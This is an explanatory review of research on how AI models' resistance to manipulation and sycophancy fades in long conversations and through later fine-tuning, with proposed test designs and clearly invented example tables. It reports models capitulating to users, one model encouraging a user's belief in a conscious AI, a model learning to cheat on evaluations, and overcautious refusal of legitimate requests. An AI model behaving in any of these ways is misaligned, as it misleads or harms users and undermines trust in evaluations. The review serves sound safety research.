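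In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Models that had drifted were more likely to do harm. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI and whose family was worried about them.

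A model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said, and much less on its earlier position, so this drift was not simply a result of accumulated text. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In another conversation, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought a model back to its normal character. Such questions could help restore a model's resistance, but this effect also complicates measurement, because a calm, factual test question could reduce the drift it is meant to measure.

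### Measuring resistance on copies

None of these studies inoculated a model first, so they show what an inoculation would have to withstand but not how long one would last. To measure that, researchers need inoculated and control conversations that are otherwise the same:

1. Half the conversations begin with an inoculation and the other half with an unrelated text of the same length.
2. The user then presents the same 50 arguments in the same order in every conversation.
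3. At turns 1, 5, 20 and 50, the researchers save a copy of the conversation, put a test question into the copy and record the answer.
4. They discard the copy and continue the original, which never contains the question or the answer.

The copies keep the test question from acting as a booster, which the rating question did in the experiments by Kanaan and colleagues. Li and colleagues did something similar in 2024, replacing the user's real message in the saved history with a test question. The test question should sound like what this user would say next, so that it doesn't calm the model down.

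A fixed sequence of arguments keeps the comparison between inoculated and control models fair, because an adaptive user would say different things to each, but it also weakens the attack. When Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at turn five fell from 50% to 20%. A reasonable compromise is to measure retention with the script and run a separate adaptive attack to estimate the worst case. A further pair of conversations, filled with 50 turns of harmless chat, would show whether the arguments weaken the inoculation or length alone does.

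The retention ratio then works as it does for people, with turns in place of days:

$$R(k) = \frac{H_{\text{inoculated}}(k) - H_{\text{control}}(k)}{H_{\text{inoculated}}(1) - H_{\text{control}}(1)}$$

Here $H(k)$ is the share of conversations in which the model still holds the correct position at turn $k$. The numbers below are invented and assume 200 conversations in each group.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 20 | Turn 50 |
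|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculated | 90% | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| Control | 60% | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| Effect (percentage points) | 30 | 35 | 25 | 6 |
| Retention | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The inoculated model gives in more often by turn five, but the control model worsens faster, so the inoculation is helping at least as much as before. The gap between the two models grows from 30 to 35 points, an increase small enough to be noise. By turn 20 the inoculated model gives in 50% of the time, yet most of the inoculation's effect remains. By turn 50 little of it seems to be left. The estimate is 6 points, with an interval from about −2 to 14, so anything from none to almost half of the original effect could remain.

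Retention therefore doesn't tell a developer whether a model is safe to use. For that, they need the first row of the table.

### Changing its mind for good reasons

A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on this test but be useless in practice, since users are often right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely objects and how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives real evidence.

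Attempts to make a model better at resisting unsupported objections often make it worse at accepting good evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stand firm on a set of fact-checking questions, it gave in to unsupported objections 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training on both goals together reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

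The same pattern appears in much stronger models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting a user's suggested answer 21% of the time compared with 78%. But Opus 5 barely distinguished between a user's hunch and a credible source, such as a textbook. It adopted the credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time.

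Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give in to users mainly because they give too much weight to claims in their context, not because they seek approval. Telling models that the user would never see the answer made little difference to how often they deferred to the user's mistake. Tang and colleagues, who found the right answer in the reasoning of models that gave in, think the models were trying to please. Both could be right, because Shapira and colleagues tested one or two turns and Tang and colleagues tested up to 25. An inoculation should teach models to weigh sources if they misjudge evidence, or give them practice in disagreeing with someone who is upset if they are trying to please.

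To decide which changes are justified, researchers need a standard. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule, which determines how far new evidence should move a belief. In terms of odds, it is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, which means odds of 9 to 1, and the user presents evidence that is three times as likely if the answer is false as if it is true. The odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the model's confidence falls to 40% instead, 15 points of the drop are justified and the other 35 are capitulation. If the user repeats the same argument ten turns later, the model's confidence should hardly move, because the repetition adds no new evidence.

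In practice, the probabilities are often hard to estimate, and preparing the two kinds of test question in advance is easier. At turn 20, one copy of the conversation receives an unsupported objection, and another receives solid evidence against something the model has got wrong. In the invented example, the inoculated model gives in to 50% of the unsupported objections and the control model to 75%. If the inoculated model also accepts only 55% of the good evidence, while the control accepts 95%, the inoculation has made the model less responsive to good and bad reasons alike, and worse at telling them apart.

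The model also has to commit to an answer before the pressure starts. Otherwise there is no earlier judgement to compare its later answers with, as *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) points out. The scoring has to separate sympathy from agreement, as *FIGS* (2026) does, because a model that tells a worried user their fear is understandable has not conceded that the fear is justified.

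### Repeating the instructions

A developer can give a model a booster mid-conversation by inserting the warning again. Li and colleagues tried this with ordinary instructions, repeating them before the user's messages in 16-turn conversations. They compared it with a method that changes the model's attention directly. If the instruction receives a share $\pi$ of the attention, the method increases that share to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the share left for the rest of the context falls from 96% to 80%.

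Both methods helped, but both also made the model lose some general knowledge. When those losses were similar, changing the attention worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later, when a booster is most needed. Repetition also uses up space in the context.

Occasional reminders may be enough to maintain a model's resistance. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models play customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and restated the goal at turns four and seven. A judge model rated how well they stuck to the goal on a five-point scale, and with reminders the ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. Reminders also reduced how far the models' word choices diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard, by 6% to 12%.

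Dongre and colleagues argue, on weaker evidence, that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower that level. But their estimate of the level for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. They also infer that a force pulls models back, because high values tended to be followed by lower ones. Purely random variation around a constant average would produce the same pattern, with a slope of about −1, and their slopes for this model were −1.05 and −1.01. The conversations were also too short to show what happens by turn 50, with only eight turns in one of the two tasks. And the drift they studied, such as a customer forgetting about a keyboard, didn't involve an attack.

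Shapira and colleagues found that instructing models not to be swayed by the user also made them accept less from credible sources. The reductions in the user's influence and in that of credible sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 in the frontier models. Similarly, the forewarning given to Gemini made it refuse half of its user's legitimate requests.

Researchers can easily run a controlled test of a reminder by copying a conversation at turn 49, then adding the reminder to one copy and an unrelated note to the other. The two copies have identical histories up to that point, which is impossible in a study of people. If the effect in the invented example had fallen from 30 points to 6 and the reminder raised it to 21, the reminder would have restored 15 of the 24 lost points, or about 63%. The researchers should then continue both copies to see how long the gain lasts.

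They should also give the reminder to control conversations, like the booster-only group proposed for people. If it works just as well there, the developer only needs to keep a recent warning in the context.

### Intervening inside the model

Lu and colleagues stabilise a model without adding any text. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the model's position on the Assistant Axis:

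$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction of the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along it and $\tau$ is the minimum. If the position is above the minimum, the method changes nothing. If the minimum is 5 and the position has drifted to 2, the method adds 3 along the axis and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

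In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. None of the reminders balanced safety and ability as well, but the harmful responses came from prompts that told the model to play a dangerous character, not from long conversations. To test capping in long conversations, Lu and colleagues replayed a few striking cases with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed in a conscious AI. These cases are encouraging, but they can't show how often capping would work.

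Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial models. It protects a model's character but not its opinions, so a model can remain a professional assistant and still end up agreeing with a false claim, such as that traffic lights weigh cars.

### What developers have said and done

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. "Degrade" here means that the training influences the replies less, since the training itself doesn't change during a conversation.

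About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates that help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up over time.

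These changes seem to have brought real progress on mental health. But we can't tell from a single reliability figure whether a model does worse at turn 50 than at turn five, and progress in one area may not carry over to others. GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, still gave in on 65% of simple factual questions within 25 turns.

Anthropic has used something closer to a booster. According to Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, the company's chat website adds an instruction to the end of a user's message once a conversation passes a certain length or an automatic filter flags something. Users don't see it, and developers who access Claude directly don't get it in the same form. The source is a user's blog, written partly in the voice of the chatbot, so the details are uncertain. The post was written after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and many of that model's users moved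 to Claude, and it describes the reminder as still in use.

Some users strongly disliked the reminder. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, feelthebern complained that it turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic and, contrary to the other account, that users could watch this happen. One angry post can't show how common the problem was, but it describes the harm we would expect from the experiments, in which a model becomes suspicious of everything instead of more discerning.

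Newer models may also need fewer reminders. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an Anthropic employee saying that the company's Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions and examples. That concerns a programming tool, not the long-conversation reminder. Still, a reminder that helped an older model could be useless or harmful in a newer one, so developers would have to repeat the test on copies with every new release.

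## Keeping a model's resistance through later training

Most language models get more training after their developer has taught them to resist manipulation. The developer then trains them to write better code, and a company that licenses one may fine-tune it on its own customer emails. This later training may weaken the model's resistance even if the new examples have nothing to do with manipulation.

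### How harmless training does damage

A model doesn't keep its resistance in a separate place. The weights that help it rebut a bad argument also help it summarise a report. At each step of fine-tuning, an algorithm moves the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the new examples:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The formula doesn't include the error on the old examples, so a step can increase that error with nothing to correct it.

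How much damage a step does depends on its direction. After thorough training, the error on the old examples is near its lowest point, where the slope is close to zero. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights then raises the old error by roughly

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the curvature, or how steeply the error rises in each direction. The weights can move a long way in a flat direction without harm, while a tiny move in a steep one can ruin the old behaviour.

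In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated this curvature for refusing harmful requests and for answering science questions. (This is not the Guo team that wrote the misinformation playbook.) The curvature for refusal was concentrated in fewer directions. After 100 harmless training examples, it had grown elevenfold in one part of the final layer, while the curvature for science questions had grown only 1.2-fold. Models that had refused almost every harmful request now complied with up to 85.7% of them, while science accuracy fell by only about 10%. Choosing examples that conflicted little with refusal did not prevent the collapse, so a developer can't rely on screening the new data.

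Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured the damage from training on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B carried out rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. In Llama-3-8B it rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and Llama's final figure ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order.

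Part of this may be a general rise in willingness to comply, since fine-tuning also made both models refuse fewer harmless requests. It isn't clear that Llama got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *d*′ measures this ability, counting refusals of harmful requests as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms. With a fairly easy set of harmless requests, a rough calculation for three of the six orders puts Llama's *d*′ at 3.2 before fine-tuning and 2.1 after it, but with a harder set it rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

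The closest evidence for manipulation comes from the control training in Kanaan and colleagues' experiments. Practice on legitimate notices alone made both models act on fraudulent ones more often.

### Forgotten, or no longer used

A model can stop using what it learned without forgetting it, as *Bad News* players may have done.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 other people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

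To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The model couldn't have relearned those answers, because they were not in the retraining data. Copies taken 150 steps into the new training still got nearly all of them right, and copies taken at the end got 96%. The model had kept almost all of the facts but no longer retrieved them when questioned. They call this "spurious forgetting". *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy at a single point in training doesn't show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden.

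Refusal seems to fail in a similar way. Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, a model's internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Starting the model's reply with typical words of refusal halved the rate of harmful answers without any new training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the same gap between reciting a rule and following it. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about a charter for assigning crews to trading ships without regard to price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with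 ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

A developer who only asks a model whether it would give in to flattery could therefore miss the loss of resistance. The result also suggests checking new training data for examples of giving in to pressure. Customer service transcripts in which 2% of the agents give in to a pushy customer might be enough to do harm, although nobody has tested this.

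### Whether early lessons last longer

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by teaching resistance earlier, before the model learns to be an assistant, and one theory gives this some support. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues compare models to elastic material that springs back towards its original shape. They measure how well a model fits a body of text by how much the model can compress the text. Further training worsens the fit to a small dataset more than the fit to a large one. Safety data are tiny compared with the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so the model tends to lose its safety behaviour and keep what it learned in pretraining.

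*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that more deeply aligned models should revert faster, because training has moved them further from their original state. In larger models the decline is faster at first and slower later, similar to the forgetting curve in people. If this applies to inoculation, a stronger first dose could have a lower retention ratio than a weaker one and still leave more protection. Ji and colleagues caution that they did not test the effect across the whole course of a model's training.

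The experiments on early lessons disagree:

- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining data. After identical later training, this model made misaligned choices in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model without the extra text.
- De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took two models that had learned to avoid self-interested misconduct and trained them further on generic questions. A model that had learned only from examples lost up to 88% of its improvement. One that had first read documents about the underlying values, an approach called midtraining, lost up to 39%. They ran each case only once.
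- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught one model compassion for animals through documents and another through questions and answers. On a test of moral reasoning, the documents led by 76.8% to 40.4%. After 2,500 unrelated examples the lead was down to 6.2 percentage points, and after 5,000 it was 0.5.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains their result, because they gave the documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas in *Alignment Pretraining* the text came first. Their comparison lacks a model that was never taught about animals, so it shows that the documents lost their advantage but not how much of either lesson remained. On another test, their model still showed more compassion for humans after later training than a model that had read about urban density.

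The kind of later training matters too. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, largely sets its values. Preference training, in which it learns from people's choices between answers, usually changes them little afterwards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the values in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But it also reports that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that some effects of midtraining did not last.

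Khursheed and colleagues tested a harder case, in which later training rewards behavior that contradicts the lesson. They taught an open OpenAI model a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained it in coding environments where cheating happened to earn rewards. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks, but on written tasks unlike those environments, it cheated less than a model that had never learned the rules. Early lessons seem more likely to last when later training doesn't reward the opposite behavior. Even when it does, some of their effect can survive on tasks unlike those in the later training.

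Damage can also spread from a narrow topic. For example, training on insecure code can make a model misbehave elsewhere, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the spread is uneven across questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could largely predict where it would appear from how close a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions got more misaligned answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. Developers should therefore test resistance on topics both near to and far from the new training data.

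### Refusing a request and holding a position

Most of this research measured whether a model refuses harmful requests or follows rules. A model could refuse to help make a poison and still accept a clever argument that vaccines don't work.

The best evidence on pressure from users comes from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining alone but present in every version that had received further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so making a model more confident may not help it resist.

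This complicates the idea that models spring back towards their pretrained behaviour. If models learn to give in during later training, springing back might make them more resistant. But a model straight out of pretraining can barely hold a conversation, so its resistance may not mean much.

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy grows when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers side with a mistaken user, but 10 of the 20 highest-rated answers do. Training towards those 20 pushes the share of agreeable answers from 30% towards 50%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can also acquire sycophancy from the models that wrote its preference data, even when the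 data look neutral.

The stability that *Value Drifts* reports may not protect a model under pressure. The study measured which positions a model takes, but a model can keep the same positions while becoming quicker to abandon them.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) added expressions of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to 296 harmful requests. Training the models to be sycophantic substantially weakened their refusals under this kind of pressure. But the study used only single-message requests and trained sycophancy directly, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or unrelated training.

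| Study | What the researchers measured | What training came before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado; Guo and colleagues | Refusal of harmful requests | Safety training, then harmless tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | Following a charter when it costs more | Documents about the charter, then examples |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | Self-interested misconduct | Training in values, then generic questions |
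| Khursheed and colleagues | Cheating on tasks | Training in rules, then rewards for cheating |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Moral reasoning about animals | Training in compassion, then unrelated examples |
| *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* | Refusal under emotional pressure | Training in sycophancy |
| Yao and colleagues | Giving up an answer when a user objects | Ordinary stages of training, with no inoculation |

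None of these studies tested whether a model trained to resist bad arguments still resists them after being trained on something else. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) trained six models on 400 examples each of persuasion that had worked on them. GPT-4o-mini then resisted 98.6% of attempts, while the Llama models resisted fewer than 14%. However, the reported tests came straight after this training. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, but Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive training on other tasks.

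### Replaying old examples

Replay works like a continuous series of boosters. The developer mixes examples from the earlier lesson into the new training data, so that the formula for each step includes the old error again. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two versions of it, using

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$ is the model's error on the written answers in the replayed examples. $L_{\text{match}}$ measures how much the model's predictions on those examples differ from the original model's. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero removes one of the two terms.

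They replayed 500 examples for every 5,000 new ones, including 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table gives averages over three task orderings.

| | Mistral: harmful requests carried out | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests carried out | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
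| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Written answers prevented the most harm, but they made both models refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. On the harder set of harmless requests, Mistral refused 66.4%, up from 13.0% before fine-tuning. By the formula used for boosters in people, this replay restored almost four times what Mistral had lost, so it amounted to extra safety training.

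Matching the original model came much closer to simply preserving its behavior, which is good only if that behavior was worth keeping. Llama had been fairly safe, and matching kept it so with almost no downside. Mistral had carried out half of all harmful requests from the start, and matching preserved most of that compliance. For a freshly inoculated model, matching would keep both its resistance and any stubbornness that came with it.

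The models learned the new tasks about equally well with or without replay, so a developer who checks only task scores will not notice the extra refusals. A more balanced set of replayed examples may reduce them. In two task orders, replaying equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered Mistral's refusal rate on the harder set by 11 to 15 percentage points, but raised the rate at which it carried out harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

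Replaying more than 20% of the old data may add little. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the original questions was 11% without replay, 77% when they kept 20% of the old data and 81% when they kept 50%. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised accuracy to 44% without any old data, but freezing too many layers slowed the new learning.

Developers also have to decide what to replay. When De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model in values, they mixed in generic questions that the model itself had answered. The model kept its general ability and still learned the values. When they added the same questions only after the training in values, its ability recovered but the values eroded. Answers from another company's model did not protect its ability at all. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) warns that answers written by an earlier,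 weaker model can pass on that model's lower ability and outdated standards. A developer can avoid this by having the current model write new answers to the old questions, provided that it still answers them well.

Replay may fail if the new training directly rewards the opposite behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding the model for following its rules while it trained in the flawed coding environments, but this did not reduce its cheating. Fixing the environments would be the better remedy.

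### Repairing the model afterwards

A repair round is closer to a booster in people, because it comes after the protection has faded. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with only a few safety examples, and Zheng and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost answers by retraining. If later training has only hidden what the model learned, a repair can be quick and take little compute.

Repairing the model afterward has drawbacks. The model is unprotected until the repair, which matters if the company has already deployed it. The repair can also undo some of the new learning, just as the new training undid the lesson. For example, De la Fuente and Conmy found that a final round meant to restore general ability wore away the values. Whatever is trained last has an advantage, so a developer who needs several repairs should probably combine them into one round.

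A hasty repair of a model's resistance to manipulation could also make it reject good evidence, as the training by Ma and colleagues did. If the test contained only bad arguments, the model would still appear to have fully recovered.

### Training that withstands later updates

Some researchers try to make boosters unnecessary by preparing the model for later changes. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues proposed two such methods in 2024, called Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine adds disturbances to the model's internal activations during safety training and requires the model to answer safely anyway:

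$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the disturbance and $\rho$ is its maximum size. Training exposes the model to the worst disturbance the algorithm can find within that limit, so later fine-tuning should have to change the model more before it stops giving the safe answer.

Booster simulates a small step of harmful training and teaches the model to change less in response to such a step. Despite its name, it is applied during the original safety training, not afterward. Both methods require extra calculations at each training step. Huang and colleagues designed them for fine-tuning on data that contain harmful examples and judged them by how often models gave harmful answers, so neither has been shown to preserve resistance to persuasion.

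Guo and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this approach. They tried two techniques that keep the model away from steep regions or restrict how far it can move. Both reduced the early collapse, but their protection weakened as fine-tuning increased. A method that seems to work after 100 new examples may therefore fail after 10,000.

Teaching values through documents first is the alternative with some direct support, since losses dropped from 88% to 39%. Anthropic also found that it improved the first effect however many examples followed, from 1,250 to 80,000. A third option is more reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits and later fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its scores fell by 0.26 points less than the original model's on three broad measures of alignment, but by only 0.07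 points less on health. The original model had not received as much reinforcement learning, so extra training of any kind might have had this effect.

Replay has the best evidence so far, mostly from tests of refusal. A developer could also add midtraining if starting from an early enough version of the model, and reserve repair for losses that show up in tests.

### Testing across checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, so researchers can follow one model through its training by testing a series of them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used checkpoints in this way to find out when sycophancy arises in three families of open models. To measure the fading of an inoculation, researchers also need models that never received one:

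1. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the inoculation and another on the same number of unrelated examples.
2. They give both copies the later training, once with replay and once without, which produces four models.
3. They save checkpoints before the later training, several times in its first few hundred steps, and at the end. The early ones are important because Zheng and colleagues' model lost almost everything within 150 steps.
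4. At each checkpoint, they test the model with unsound arguments that appeared in neither the inoculation nor the replay, including some that use unfamiliar techniques.
5. They also present sound arguments against answers that the model has got wrong.

The unsound arguments should include moral and social pressure as well as faulty logic. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* gives praise and disappointment as examples. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a user claims to be a senior physician and repeats the same objection for ten turns. Refusal of harmful requests should be scored separately.

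Including sound arguments in the test keeps evaluators from mistaking stubbornness for resistance. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models with both sound and misleading arguments. On one set of knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 85% of valid corrections, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99%. A model that starts at 85% can become only a little more stubborn before users are worse off, while one that starts at 99% has a larger margin.

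In an invented scenario, a company trains its model on 5,000 examples, mostly of customer service. In the replay versions, 500 of these (a replay share of 10%) come from the inoculation, half of them bad arguments with rebuttals and half valid corrections that the model accepts. In the other versions, those 500 examples cover an unrelated topic. All scores in the table are also invented.

| | Holds firm against unsound arguments: before | After 500 examples | After 5,000 examples | Accepts sound arguments: before | After 5,000 examples |
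|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculated, no replay | 80% | 62% | 55% | 85% | 90% |
| Inoculated, 10% replay | 80% | 74% | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Never inoculated, no replay | 50% | 46% | 45% | 90% | 92% |
| Never inoculated, 10% replay | 50% | 58% | 65% | 90% | 82% |

Before the later training, the inoculation's effect is 80 − 50, or 30 percentage points. Without replay, the effect falls to 55 − 45, or 10 points, a retention ratio of 0.33. With replay, the inoculated model ends 30 points above the model that received neither inoculation nor replay, so replay seems to have preserved the whole effect.

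The last row shows that replay didn't preserve the original inoculation. Replay also raised the score of the model without an inoculation by 20 points, from 45% to 65%. The original inoculation adds only 10 points with or without replay, so the 500 examples taught resistance anew. A company that only wants a resistant model may not care, but it could have skipped the original inoculation and accepted 65% instead of 75%.

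The result is less impressive when responses to sound arguments are included. Discernment can be measured as *d*′, counting acceptance of a sound argument as a hit and giving in to an unsound one as a false alarm. The inoculated model's *d*′ was 1.88 before the later training and fell to 1.41 without replay and 1.52 with it. Replay recovered 20 of the 25 points of lost firmness but less than a quarter of the lost discernment. The company should try again with more valid corrections among the replayed examples.

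It can also test whether the model without replay has lost what it learned from inoculation or only stopped using it. Following Zheng and colleagues, it could briefly retrain both that model and the never-inoculated model on half of the manipulation techniques, then test them on the other half. If the inoculated model's score jumps from 55% to 78% and the other's rises only from 45% to 50%, the inoculated model had kept most of what it learned, and a short round of retraining would be enough.

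About 100 arguments per test would usually be enough to detect a 20-point difference between two particular models. But a difference between one pair of models can't show that replay would help again, because the same training with a different random order of examples can produce a noticeably different model. The company should repeat the whole procedure at least three times, and more often if the results vary widely.
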